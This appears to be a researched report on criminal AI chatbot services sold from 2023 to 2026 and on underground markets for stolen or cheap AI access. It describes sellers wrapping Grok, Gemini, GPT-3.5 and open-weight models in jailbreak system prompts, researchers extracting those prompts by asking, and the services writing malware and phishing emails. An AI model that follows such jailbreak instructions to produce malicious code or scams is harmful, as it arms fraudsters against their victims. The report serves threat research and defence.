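| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | open-weight | uncensored | download link, classifier |

Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's models and one on an open-weight model. Lin and colleagues instead sort models by whether they refuse requests, and they count four of the seven as "uncensored". Their label covers the Davinci models, which would write malicious code without a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't even add hidden instructions to the customer's request. Three of the four "uncensored" services sent requests to OpenAI's own servers, though the label could easily suggest that criminals were running downloaded models themselves. The split between OpenAI's models and open-weight models is therefore more relevant to who could have seen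 and stopped the misuse.

The paper's overview of the 14 services lists EscapeGPT under "Uncensored LLM", but the traffic and the classifier both pointed to GPT-3.5, which the researchers count as censored. In the slides that Lin and colleagues presented in August 2024, the same column is headed "Claimed Infrastructure". The column therefore recorded what sellers advertised, and the classifier result is better evidence of which model EscapeGPT used. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 follow-up to the Trend Micro report, also describes EscapeGPT's seller as quite open about offering a jailbreak of OpenAI's models.

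The slides also assign CodeGPT and MakerGPT to GPT-3.5, bringing the count of services built on OpenAI models to eight out of nine. A comparison in the paper supports this for MakerGPT. The researchers ran publicly available jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and measured how closely the resulting code resembled the services' code, on a scale where 1 means identical. MakerGPT's closest match scored 0.84, so its customers were paying for something they could have found free online.

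The seller of BLACKHATGPT, who had taken the researchers' money and sent nothing, made demonstration videos to suggest that it was an entirely new model. One video showed a web address, which TrendAI opened to find an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. Including BLACKHATGPT, ten services have an identified backend, and nine of them use OpenAI. The other four, whose backends nobody identified in this way, are DarkBERT, DarkBARD and the two most famous names of 2023, WormGPT and FraudGPT.

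Trend Micro was probably too dismissive of some of the other chatbots. According to SecurityWeek (2024), it classed XXXGPT, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT as potential scams, along with FraudGPT. Lin and colleagues obtained all three and got answers from each, though XXXGPT's were mostly useless.

Evil-GPT, which sold for $10, may have been only a short program that relied on OpenAI's service. Sancho and Ciancaglini report that a forum member who had tried it said it needed an OpenAI key to work. If so, buyers had to supply their own access to OpenAI, and anyone who used a key from their own account was misusing an ordinary OpenAI account. Another member thought Evil-GPT might still be a bargain if it came with somebody else's key.

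### The free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT

Lin and colleagues also looked for criminal chatbots that anyone could use without paying a seller. They searched Poe and a similar platform, FlowGPT, with 73 keywords drawn from the underground advertisements and found 749 chatbots. They narrowed these to 571 with software that flags offensive text. They then asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing pages, sending each request three times, and kept the chatbots that gave at least one usable answer. That left 198 "projects", 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

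Of the projects, 99% ran on closed models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them, 14 used Anthropic's Claude-instant, six used GPT-4 and two used Claude 2. The other two, both on FlowGPT, used the open-weight model Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for role-play.

That figure depends heavily on where the researchers looked. Poe and FlowGPT let people build a chatbot by choosing a model from a menu and writing instructions for it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no reason to publish a page there, so counting chatbots on these platforms can't show how many offenders host their own models.

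The figure still shows that, at least in 2023, builders preferred a model with better-known jailbreaks to an open-weight one. The paper mentions Llama 2 among the models on offer, so builders could have chosen an open-weight model with no extra effort, but hardly any did. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular because it had no limit on the number of requests and because more jailbreaks were circulating for it than for GPT-4. Llama 2 also had refusal training, so choosing it would not have removed the need for a jailbreak.

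Most of these products consisted of a paragraph of text. Any visitor could read the jailbreak on 143 of the projects. The other 55 hid theirs, but 54 of those chatbots repeated their instructions when the researchers asked them to.

The people who own or use a malicious project are not necessarily criminals. The 198 projects had 163 owners, some of whom may just have enjoyed breaking the rules. The projects on FlowGPT had an average usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for 100 ordinary chatbots chosen at random. But a chatbot that refuses nothing also attracts people who want crude jokes or sexual role-play, and the usage counts do not distinguish them from people writing phishing emails.

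The platforms add another company between the chatbot and the model's developer. When someone used XXXGPT's demonstration copy, the request went through Poe to OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly cut off Poe's access without also cutting off many lawful users, so Poe was in the best position to remove the chatbot. XXXGPT broke Poe's rules, yet the demonstration copy stayed online throughout the researchers' observation period, from July 2023 to March 2024. The companies that hosted the sellers' shopfronts and handled their cryptocurrency payments were just as slow to act.

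### What buyers got for their money

Most subscriptions to the paid services cost between $65 and $199 a month. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with the $399 that a conventional malware seller charged and conclude that the chatbots were the cheaper way to get malicious code. The comparison is fair only if the chatbots produce code that works.

The researchers tested the nine services with requests taken from screenshots in the sellers' own advertisements: 21 for code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages. They sent each request to every service three times. Code counted as compiling if a computer could turn it into a program that runs, whether or not the program did any harm. An email had to be readable and get past a commercial spam filter. A phishing page had to open in a browser and escape detection by VirusTotal, a website that checks files and links with many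 security products.

| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Emails that passed | Phishing pages that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 0% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 0% | 13% |
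| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT, one of the most expensive, did worse than the $10 Evil-GPT on code and emails. Most of the email and page figures are based on only 15 answers, so small differences between services mean little.

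The backend model explains the quality of a service's code better than the price does. The three Davinci services all ranked near the top for code because the model was capable and didn't refuse requests. Except for EscapeGPT, the GPT-3.5 services did badly and often returned no code. XXXGPT, for example, produced code for only 14% of requests. OpenAI's guardrails evidently still blocked requests even after the seller had added a jailbreak. FreedomGPT, the only service with an open-weight model, produced code for 90% of requests, but most of it wouldn't compile. In 2023, buyers who chose an open-weight model to avoid refusals got much worse code.

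The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two published flaws in VICIdial, a system for running call centres, and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked against a test installation. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven programs from XXXGPT and BadGPT did succeed against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training system, so the services could produce textbook attacks but could not adapt them to a real target.

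For fraud, the emails matter more. Lin and colleagues showed 83 adults in the United States a mixture of emails and asked which were phishing. Participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by the criminal chatbots, but only 69% of those from before the release of GPT-3.5, which people had presumably written. The gap was wider for phishing pages (73% and 58%). Participants also mistook 93 of 250 genuine emails for phishing.

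The test shows that paying for a criminal chatbot and typing in the obvious request gave no advantage over older scams. It doesn't show that people write better scams than language models do. The chatbots had received the blunt requests that sellers use in advertisements, and 77% of their emails urgently demanded account details or money, compared with 30% of the older emails. Most of the other older emails tried to start a conversation or get the recipient to open an attachment, which looks less suspicious. A fraudster could have asked a chatbot for that kind of email too. The researchers had also removed sender addresses and links, which often reveal that a real email is phishing.

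Lin and colleagues then looked for signs that offenders had used the services' output against real victims. They compared the output with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages and found no match close enough to suggest a common origin. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malicious programs either. But a language model rarely produces the same text twice, so this search would miss nearly all real use.

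### The day Davinci was switched off

On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. These models were available only through OpenAI's API, and Lin and colleagues found no copies on the main sites for sharing models and code. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT therefore could not continue in the form the researchers had tested. Their sellers could switch to another model, but a newer OpenAI model would bring back the refusals these three had avoided, and an open-weight model would probably perform worse.

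The retirement, a decision about OpenAI's product range, disabled three of the seven services in the table, all among the four best at writing code. FreedomGPT's model was still available for anyone to download. Lin and colleagues do not present the retirement as a response to abuse, and OpenAI may never have known that these services existed.

### WormGPT and the argument over its model

A seller calling himself Last announced WormGPT on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, he charged €100 a month or €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. Journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2023), traced the name Last to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal who had previously sold data-stealing malware. The programmer said in an interview that other coders had done about two-thirds of the work and that roughly 200 customers had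 paid.

By then he was adding guardrails. He told Krebs that WormGPT now refused requests about murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking the emails that trick companies into paying false invoices. He wanted people to see the service as "uncensored" rather than criminal, but on the forums he was still promising malware that antivirus programs would miss. Sales stopped on 8 August 2023, and he blamed the media attention. Rapid7 (2026) describes other sellers who have used the name since.

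Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in Bitcoin and Ethereum payments for WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, between July and September 2023. That is about what a modest small business earns in two months. Divided among 200 customers, it comes to about $142 each, slightly more than a month's subscription, which roughly fits the seller's account. But the payments continued for a month after he announced the closure, and the researchers received nothing for their own payment. He may have kept taking money without providing access. Some of the money may also have gone to an impostor, since Kaspersky (2023) found several websites that appeared to be phishing pages offering criminals fake access to WormGPT. The total may therefore have been split among several people.

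Accounts of what WormGPT ran on conflict. Last told Krebs that it had used GPT-J 6B since its launch, a fairly small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On Hack Forums, he had also insisted that WormGPT was a fully customised system and not a jailbreak of ChatGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it was most likely the only real custom model that anyone had advertised there, though they didn't know what data he had trained it on.

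Hughes and colleagues, however, call WormGPT "a jailbroken model". They also quote a farewell message from the apparent developers of a criminal chatbot, who complained of unfair press coverage and admitted that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues withhold the product's name and date the message to spring 2024, so it may not be about WormGPT. But the complaint is very similar, and the developers also said in the message that their product used GPT-J 6B. In a review quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, a buyer dismissed WormGPT as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and just as restrictive. The buyer could have been describing a wrapper around ChatGPT, the service after Last had added his restrictions, or a copy from one of the fake shops.

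The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. Last told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI "or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", meaning that it gave similar results. "Unrestricted ChatGPT" may be the same loose comparison. He also advertised several AI models, so the service could have used both GPT-J and an OpenAI model.

His statements are weak evidence by themselves. A seller who charges €100 a month has a motive to deny that he is selling a free jailbreak, and after bad publicity he has a motive to say that his product was nothing special. Lin and colleagues offer one small independent clue. They compared code shown in the services' advertisements with code from jailbroken GPT-3.5, and WormGPT was the only service whose code was, on average, less similar to the GPT-3.5 code than to the other criminal chatbots' code. The difference was tiny, and the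 sample consisted of screenshots that the seller had picked.

GPT-J is the more likely model behind WormGPT, but nobody has published the kind of evidence that identified the models behind BadGPT and WolfGPT. Lin and colleagues included GPT-J among their classifier's six candidate models, but they had no working copy of WormGPT to test. If WormGPT did run on GPT-J, the 2023 count is nine services on OpenAI's models and two on open-weight models. It would also mean that no AI company could have restricted what WormGPT's customers asked for, and that only its seller tried to.

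## What is inside the criminal AI services sold in 2025 and 2026?

The seller known as Last stopped selling WormGPT in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. By late 2025, Trend Micro had found several Telegram channels and chatbots calling themselves WormGPT, and thought it very unlikely that any of them shared anything but the name with the original. The operators of one website with a similar name were asking for money to build an unrestricted model, and said that 147 investors had already put in more than $3 million. Trend Micro doubts this claim, which would mean an average of over $20,000 per investor.

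Most of the evidence about which models these services used in 2025 and 2026 comes from security companies that examined one or two services each. Some of their methods are much stronger than others. Some companies only asked the chatbot what it was, while others read its code. In one case, the company that made the model checked its own records.

### Asking the chatbot

Simonovich (2025), working for the security company Cato Networks, examined two services in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*. A seller called xzin0vich announced one on BreachForums in October 2024, and a seller called keanu announced the other in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram. About 7,500 people had joined xzin0vich's channel, but Simonovich does not say how many people paid for either service.

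Simonovich asked each bot for a phishing email and for a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer, and both complied. He then jailbroke the bots to find out which models they ran on. keanu's bot answered that it was powered by Grok. A few days later, he got it to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the operator adds to each request. The prompt told Grok to play a character and get around its guardrails. When he tried again after a few more days, the operator had changed the prompt and added orders not to reveal it.

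A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence. Language models are trained partly on text that other models wrote, so they sometimes give the wrong name, and an operator can tell them to give any name. But keanu had no obvious reason to make his bot credit Grok, and the hidden instructions are consistent with the answer. The evidence doesn't include network traffic, which Lin and colleagues used to identify BadGPT in 2023. A customer of a Telegram bot exchanges data only with Telegram and can't see the request that the operator's server sends to the model.

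The evidence about xzin0vich's bot is better. Its hidden instructions included an order not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. There would be little point in writing that for a different model. The bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral, such as how many of its internal sub-networks it uses at a time. Simonovich treats these details as further support and has "high confidence" that the bot runs on Mixtral. They add less than he suggests, because a model can't inspect its own construction, and another model could have repeated the figures Mistral had published. He also thinks someone probably fine-tuned the bot on illicit material, but he describes no test that would show this.

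Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested another service with the same name, which it calls WormGPT 4. Advertisements for it began around 27 September 2025, with prices of $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Unit 42 asked the service for a script to lock all PDF files on a Windows computer, and it produced one that Unit 42 calls functional. It also wrote a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours before the price doubled.

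These tests show what WormGPT 4 will do, but the model behind it is still unknown. Its developers won't say whether they altered a model or just jailbreak someone else's. Unit 42 calls it a "purpose-built" model, but its evidence can't establish that, because any capable model would write the same script and note once it stopped refusing. Rapid7 counts WormGPT 4 among the recent WormGPT copycats, which it says are often wrappers around Grok or Mixtral. That claim is about the copycats as a group, and Grok and Mixtral are the models Simonovich had found in other sellers' bots.

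### Xanthorox and Google's records

Xanthorox was one of the more expensive chatbots on sale, at $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra features. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. He said it used custom-built models on its own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He was unusually open for a seller in this market, with a public website and a YouTube channel of tutorials. He described the product as a tool for ethical hacking and threatened to ban customers who used it to clone bank websites.

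Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested these claims for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Xanthorox wrote clear, working code for running a concealed payload and for disguising JavaScript. But its switch for internet access only produced an error message, and the chatbot had no knowledge of fairly recent security flaws and no stolen data to offer.

It also readily revealed its system prompt, which contained a jailbreak and instructions to behave like a flirtatious woman. The researchers could see no criminal use for those instructions. The jailbreak suggests that the developer did not control the underlying model. A developer who did could have started from one of the many free uncensored models, and would not need to bypass guardrails on every request.

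When the researchers asked Xanthorox which model it ran on, it repeatedly answered Google's Gemini Pro. Gemini is closed, and Google calls its downloadable models Gemma. The researchers inferred the version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the amount of text Xanthorox reported it could handle at once, but this relies on another self-report and is much less certain. Their view that someone had fine-tuned the model to drop its restrictions is equally uncertain, because they based it on the chatbot's own summary of its fine-tuning data, and a model has no access to a list of its training data.

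Google told Trend Micro that it had investigated and that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of its policy. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, joined together with open-source software, and was not a custom AI. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

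This is the strongest identification of any service here, because Google can see which accounts use Gemini and what they send. A company is also unlikely to admit falsely that its model powered a hacking tool. But Google doesn't name the other products or say how much the service relied on Gemini. It is also unclear whether the action ended Xanthorox, since Rapid7 still described it as an emerging platform in June.

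Sancho and colleagues think that dependence on Google also explains some of Xanthorox's faults. If the product had let customers browse criminal websites through Gemini, Google would have been more likely to notice, so the operator had to limit what his "unrestricted" AI could do to avoid losing it.

### Reading the code

KawaiiGPT is a free program that appeared in July 2025. Its maker says it uses a custom-built model, and Unit 42 left open whether this was true. Trend Micro reports that it is a wrapper relying on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Trend Micro doesn't describe how it checked, but the program is public, so other people can read it and correct a mistake. Unit 42's installation times also suggest that the program is a wrapper. Installation often took less than five minutes, which would be surprising if the program came with a large model, since such models run to many gigabytes.

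KawaiiGPT can be installed on a laptop, but it sends requests elsewhere rather than running DeepSeek or Kimi-K2 locally, even though both models are open-weight. Its maker claimed more than 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week, while its Telegram channel had 180 members in early November 2025. When Unit 42 asked for an email from a fake bank, KawaiiGPT wrote one with an urgent demand to verify the account.

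The code behind a newer service, Kriminal, is more informative. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) attributes the research to ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, and dates it to 19 August. Kriminal promises an AI with no filters and has an ordinary website that turns up in Google searches. An advertisement on a cybercrime network says it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

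ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that this is false. The code that Kriminal's website sent to visitors' browsers included a list of its suppliers, each with the billing page where the operators top up their credit. The list describes xAI, the maker of Grok, as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs", meaning that Grok produces most of the answers. It also includes OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, as the source of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, and a separate company that provides web search.

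When ThreatDown then questioned the chatbot, it identified itself as Grok 4, named the same search company and recited its system prompt, which contained a jailbreak. The researchers call such answers "suggestive, not evidence", and their own results illustrate why, because the code lists versions of Grok 3. The list may be out of date, or the chatbot may be wrong about its version, but the code and the chatbot's answer both point to xAI.

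The supplier list is strong evidence because the operators had a practical use for it and it contradicts their advertising, but it doesn't show how many requests went to each supplier. The evidence is weaker for Claude, which Kriminal offers for long documents at 15 cents a message, compared with 10 cents for Grok. The code doesn't show how the operators get access to Claude, so they might be buying it, using someone else's key, or putting Claude's name on another model.

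Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 are open-weight, but Kriminal gets both through OpenRouter, which can close Kriminal's account just as xAI can. ThreatDown argues that the service is hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part. That is fair for the payment company, which sees little more than a cryptocurrency payment. xAI sees more because it receives the requests and, according to the code, every chat uses its model.

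Kriminal sells subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month. It claimed on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840, though subscriptions could have earned more. The user and message counts may be invented, but even if they are accurate, they are little evidence that people were doing much of their work with it.

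### A leak with paying customers in it

The best evidence about an open-weight backend comes from the leaked source code of a criminal AI service. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the code for an annual report they released in December 2026. According to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), the code contained an open model from Mistral, and the system prompt instructed it to pretend to be an AI without restrictions.

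Customers were paying for a chatbot that summarised cybersecurity articles they could have read for free. The advertisements had also promised that it could automatically scan ports, which means looking for ways into a computer over a network, and generate viruses that keep changing their form, but it could do neither.

Source code is much stronger evidence of the underlying model than a chatbot's answers are, although a leaked copy can differ from the version customers used. The published accounts don't name the service or say where the model ran. The operator could have run Mistral's model on a rented server or bought its answers through an API, as Kriminal does. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) includes Mistral-7B in its keywords. If that is the model, it is a small one from 2023 that runs on a decent home computer.

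More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had bought paid access, so at most one in 20 became a customer. Some of the others were probably just curious, and some may have been researchers or police. Nearly all the figures for the other services are for registered users or Telegram members, so they may overstate the number of paying customers.

The researchers found sellers charging $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models that they presented as hacking AI. If all 200 customers had paid once at prices in that range, the operator would have taken in $12,000 to $140,000. But the range is for the market as a whole, and this service may have charged a different price. CNews reports that subscriptions usually cost $20 to $50 a month, so some of the higher prices may be for longer access.

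### Services known mainly from advertisements

Luciferus, the subject of Sophos' *Devil's advocate?*, appeared on the Exploit forum in August 2026. The seller, who had joined the forum in April, said that Luciferus ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, or weights. Sophos could not verify this. Even if the size is correct, the model may not be proprietary, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is about the same size.

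According to Markovic, the researchers suspect, with low confidence, that Luciferus is really built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. In their one test, they asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer. It replied with an explanation in Russian and some code, which they did not run, so they don't know whether it works.

The service's price is also uncertain. Its forum advertisement lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but its website lists them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14 under different names.

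Sophos thinks Luciferus may last longer than a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude because its seller seems to run the model himself. This prediction depends on the low-confidence guess about the backend. Kriminal's seller also claimed to have his own model, and an outsider who got malware from Kriminal would have had no reason to doubt him.

Less is known about the other services. GhostGPT is a Telegram chatbot whose sellers promise uncensored answers and ease of use, but Rapid7 notes that few of its abilities have been independently confirmed. Trend Micro found that DevilGPT was mostly a collection of other AI tools. DIG AI is also known mainly from advertising or brief tests, as are APEX AI and MessiahGPT, which Trellix described in August 2026. These may all be real products, but there is no good evidence of which backend any of them uses.

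### Eight services compared

The table includes WormGPT 4, whose backend is unknown, because leaving it out would make the evidence look more complete than it is. The confidence ratings reflect how each backend was identified, and some differ from the researchers' own.

| Service | Date | Backend | Closed or open-weight | Method of identification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (xzin0vich) | announced October 2024, examined 2025 | Mixtral | open-weight | hidden instructions, chatbot's answers | fairly high |
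| WormGPT (keanu) | announced February 2025, examined 2025 | Grok | closed | chatbot's answers, hidden instructions | medium |
| Xanthorox | announced October 2024, confirmed by February 2026 | Gemini and other commercial products | closed, at least partly | tests, then Google's investigation | very high for Gemini |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | both | Trend Micro's analysis of a public program | fairly high |
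| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | unknown | unknown | none | none |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | mainly Grok, also Mistral Large and Llama 3.3; Claude offered | mainly closed | supplier list in the website's code | high for Grok, low for Claude |
| Unnamed leaked service | December 2026 | a Mistral model | open-weight | leaked source code | high |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | possibly Qwen | open-weight | Sophos's assessment | low |

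Seven of the eight services have a named backend. Four of them use a closed model for at least some of their answers: keanu's WormGPT, Xanthorox, KawaiiGPT and Kriminal. The other three, or two if Luciferus is excluded, are linked only to open-weight models.

The same four services are wrappers when counted by route. The other three could also be wrappers, or their sellers could be running the models on their own hardware, but nobody has published evidence that would settle it.

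Nearly all the services identified in 2023 used OpenAI's models, but none of these seven is known to use them. Sellers may have found Grok and Gemini easier to jailbreak or cheaper to get. However, OpenAI's absence from such a short list could easily be chance, since Trend Micro says in general terms that criminal services still exploit ChatGPT.

These numbers can't be read as market shares, because researchers examined the services they could get into rather than a random sample. They often got in because the seller had made a mistake, such as leaving a list of suppliers in a website or losing the source code. A more careful seller would be missing from the table or listed with an unknown backend.

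The methods are probably also better at identifying closed models. A wrapper often contains a jailbreak that investigators can extract, and the company behind the model can confirm what they found. An operator who runs an uncensored model on his own server may need no hidden instructions, and no AI company has any record of him. Leaks are an exception to this bias because they could expose either kind of service. Positive Technologies was able to name Mistral only because someone leaked the code.

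The services also can't be weighted by size. Kriminal's figure of 2,300 "active users" comes from its own homepage, the 7,500 people in xzin0vich's channel joined for free, and the only reasonable estimate of paying customers is for an unnamed service. As with the free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, even a complete list would leave out offenders who run their own models.

### Has anyone trained a model for crime?

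No published investigation has shown that a criminal AI service runs on a model trained from scratch for crime. The sellers of Xanthorox, KawaiiGPT, Kriminal and Luciferus all claimed to have their own model. Investigators traced the first three to models from ordinary AI companies and could not verify the claim about Luciferus. At the end of 2025, Trend Micro looked for models that criminals had built and were running on their own infrastructure, and found none. Google also reports that offenders struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones.

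The reason is mostly the cost of training a leading model. A hobbyist can train a very small language model from scratch, but it would write worse than models anyone can download for free, so a seller would gain nothing except being able to say truthfully that the model was built from scratch. More elaborate tools also mostly reuse existing work. BI.ZONE found that most of the systems sold on forums for automating whole attacks are based on open-source platforms for security testing.

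Fine-tuning for crime is far cheaper and harder to rule out. Simonovich suspected it in xzin0vich's bot, and Sancho and colleagues suspected it in Xanthorox, but neither had access to the weights or the training data. A private group could also have a specialised model that it never advertises. That possibility is a reason for caution about what the most capable offenders have, but it doesn't make the sellers' claims more believable.

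### What buyers pay for

If the model is an ordinary one, the most useful thing on sale is probably the hidden instructions, which save subscribers from having to find a jailbreak and replace it when it stops working. But researchers got both Kriminal and Xanthorox to output theirs just by asking, so a customer with his own account for the underlying model could have copied them and cancelled his subscription.

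These services also sell convenience. Kriminal combines a chatbot with web search, a place to run code and four "agents", including one for social engineering and inventing identities and another for tracing money. It charges between 55 and 90 cents for a file of public information about a person. Someone could assemble all this from legitimate services, but it would take time and several accounts. Rapid7 thinks that most buyers of FraudGPT, a brand from 2023 that is still on sale, want help with the whole sequence of a fraud, from finding targets to writing scripts, and have little interest in complex malware. Rapid7 offers no sales data to support this claim, but it fits what Dupont and colleagues saw on the forums.

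It is more doubtful that buyers get anonymity. Kriminal takes cryptocurrency and doesn't check who its customers are, but its operators and xAI can still read what customers type. Xanthorox charged $300 a month for an AI that supposedly kept everything on its own servers, but it sent at least some customer requests to Google.

Some buyers, like the 200 in the leak, pay for something they could have had for free. Fraudsters have the least reason to buy. The man posing as a timber supplier could pay Kriminal 10 cents for his note about new bank details, which would keep his name out of xAI's records, but Grok would write the same note if he asked from his own account.

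## How do offenders get cheap or stolen access to mainstream AI?

Offenders can use Grok or Claude without putting their own names on the account by buying a login or an API key, often for much less than the AI company charges. In June 2025, a seller on the Exploit forum asked $80 for a Google account with an AI Ultra subscription, which cost $250 a month. A month later, a BreachForums member explained how to claim Google's free student offer using a made-up student's details.

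Dupont and colleagues, who quote both posts, found fairly little discussion of this kind. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about reselling OpenAI credit increased a few months after ChatGPT's release. Fixed Intel, reposting research by Flare, lists ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Claude Pro, Perplexity, and Microsoft Copilot bundled with Office accounts among the subscriptions on sale. Sophos saw sellers offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These sellers were new to the underground markets, but other members soon endorsed them.

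### Where the accounts and keys come from

Much of the theft starts with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, files and login sessions from an infected computer. A login session keeps someone signed in to a website, so a thief with a copy may be able to use the account without the password. Criminals sell this data in bundles and give some away as samples. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses a sample that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries.

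Okta, which sells login security, concludes that most of these machines held AI-related sessions, which is true only if every Google login counts. Google sessions were on 4,144 of the machines, but the same login opens Gmail, Gemini and everything else Google offers, so many of the owners may never have used Gemini. The figure for Anthropic is more informative, since its logins have few uses besides Claude. The sample held 561 Anthropic sessions from 404 machines (7%), and 164 of those sessions had not yet expired. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026), Anthropic has found intruders using up its customers' quotas through stolen sessions.

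The same sample contained only 24 working API keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. But criminals can also get keys without infecting a computer. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches public code for them.

Other suppliers abuse the free credit that cloud providers and AI companies offer to attract new customers. Someone who opens hundreds of accounts can collect the credit on each one. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, from August 2026, describes a service called Poison Claude that pools accounts with $100 of free Amazon credit. It sends each customer's request through one of these accounts and charges 5–15% of the official price. At that rate, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, or twice as much if the operator also collects the second $100 Amazon offered for completing certain tasks. The business therefore makes money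 only if opening an account costs almost nothing.

Poison Claude accidentally exposed a count of 881 users, 872 of them labeled "active". Almost no subscription business has 99% of its customers active, so "active" probably means only that the account was open. A second service that Okta examined had fewer than 1,000 users and claimed to run on credits meant for startups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

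Automated registration makes this possible. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts by probable bots to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, from 251 internet addresses. Okta dates the attempts to between June 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 90 a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a summary of the same research by an Okta director, puts them all in one month of 2026, or roughly 3,500 a day. One month seems more likely, because a single mistyped year would explain the longer period.

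Schematical's *Bad Actors are scamming tokens off of AI compute providers* cites a broader estimate from the payments company Stripe that a bad actor is behind one in six attempted sign-ups and that free-trial abuse more than doubled in six months. Stripe has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a tool for blocking such sign-ups, but it also sees an enormous number of them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) also reports that markets for mass-produced accounts have kept growing since late 2024, and blames email providers for making the first step so easy.

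Some sellers pay for the accounts they resell. According to the website Devtake, suppliers in China split $200 Claude subscriptions among dozens of users. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* describes criminals who instead charged Claude gift subscriptions to their victims' cards. Anthropic said it was cancelling the fraudulent subscriptions it identified and issuing refunds.

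### The brokers

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to access someone else's language model (Sysdig 2026). The person who steals the credentials is often not the one who uses them. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some attackers only wanted free AI, while others sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people banned by AI companies. Attackers at first used the models already enabled in a stolen cloud account, but by September 2024 they were trying to enable new ones, so a company could be billed for a model it had never used.

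In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a more organised trade in stolen access. Their company, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners found exposed servers, and within two to eight hours machines linked to an online marketplace tested whether the models on them worked. The marketplace advertised discounted access to more than 30 AI providers and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. The 35,000 sessions overstate the size of this trade because, by late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate operation looking for ways into company networks.

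Many of the targets were servers, often without a password, on which companies ran models themselves. Models run this way are usually open-weight. A marketplace customer could therefore be using an open-weight model that an unsuspecting business had installed on hardware it was paying for.

The best-documented case involves a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

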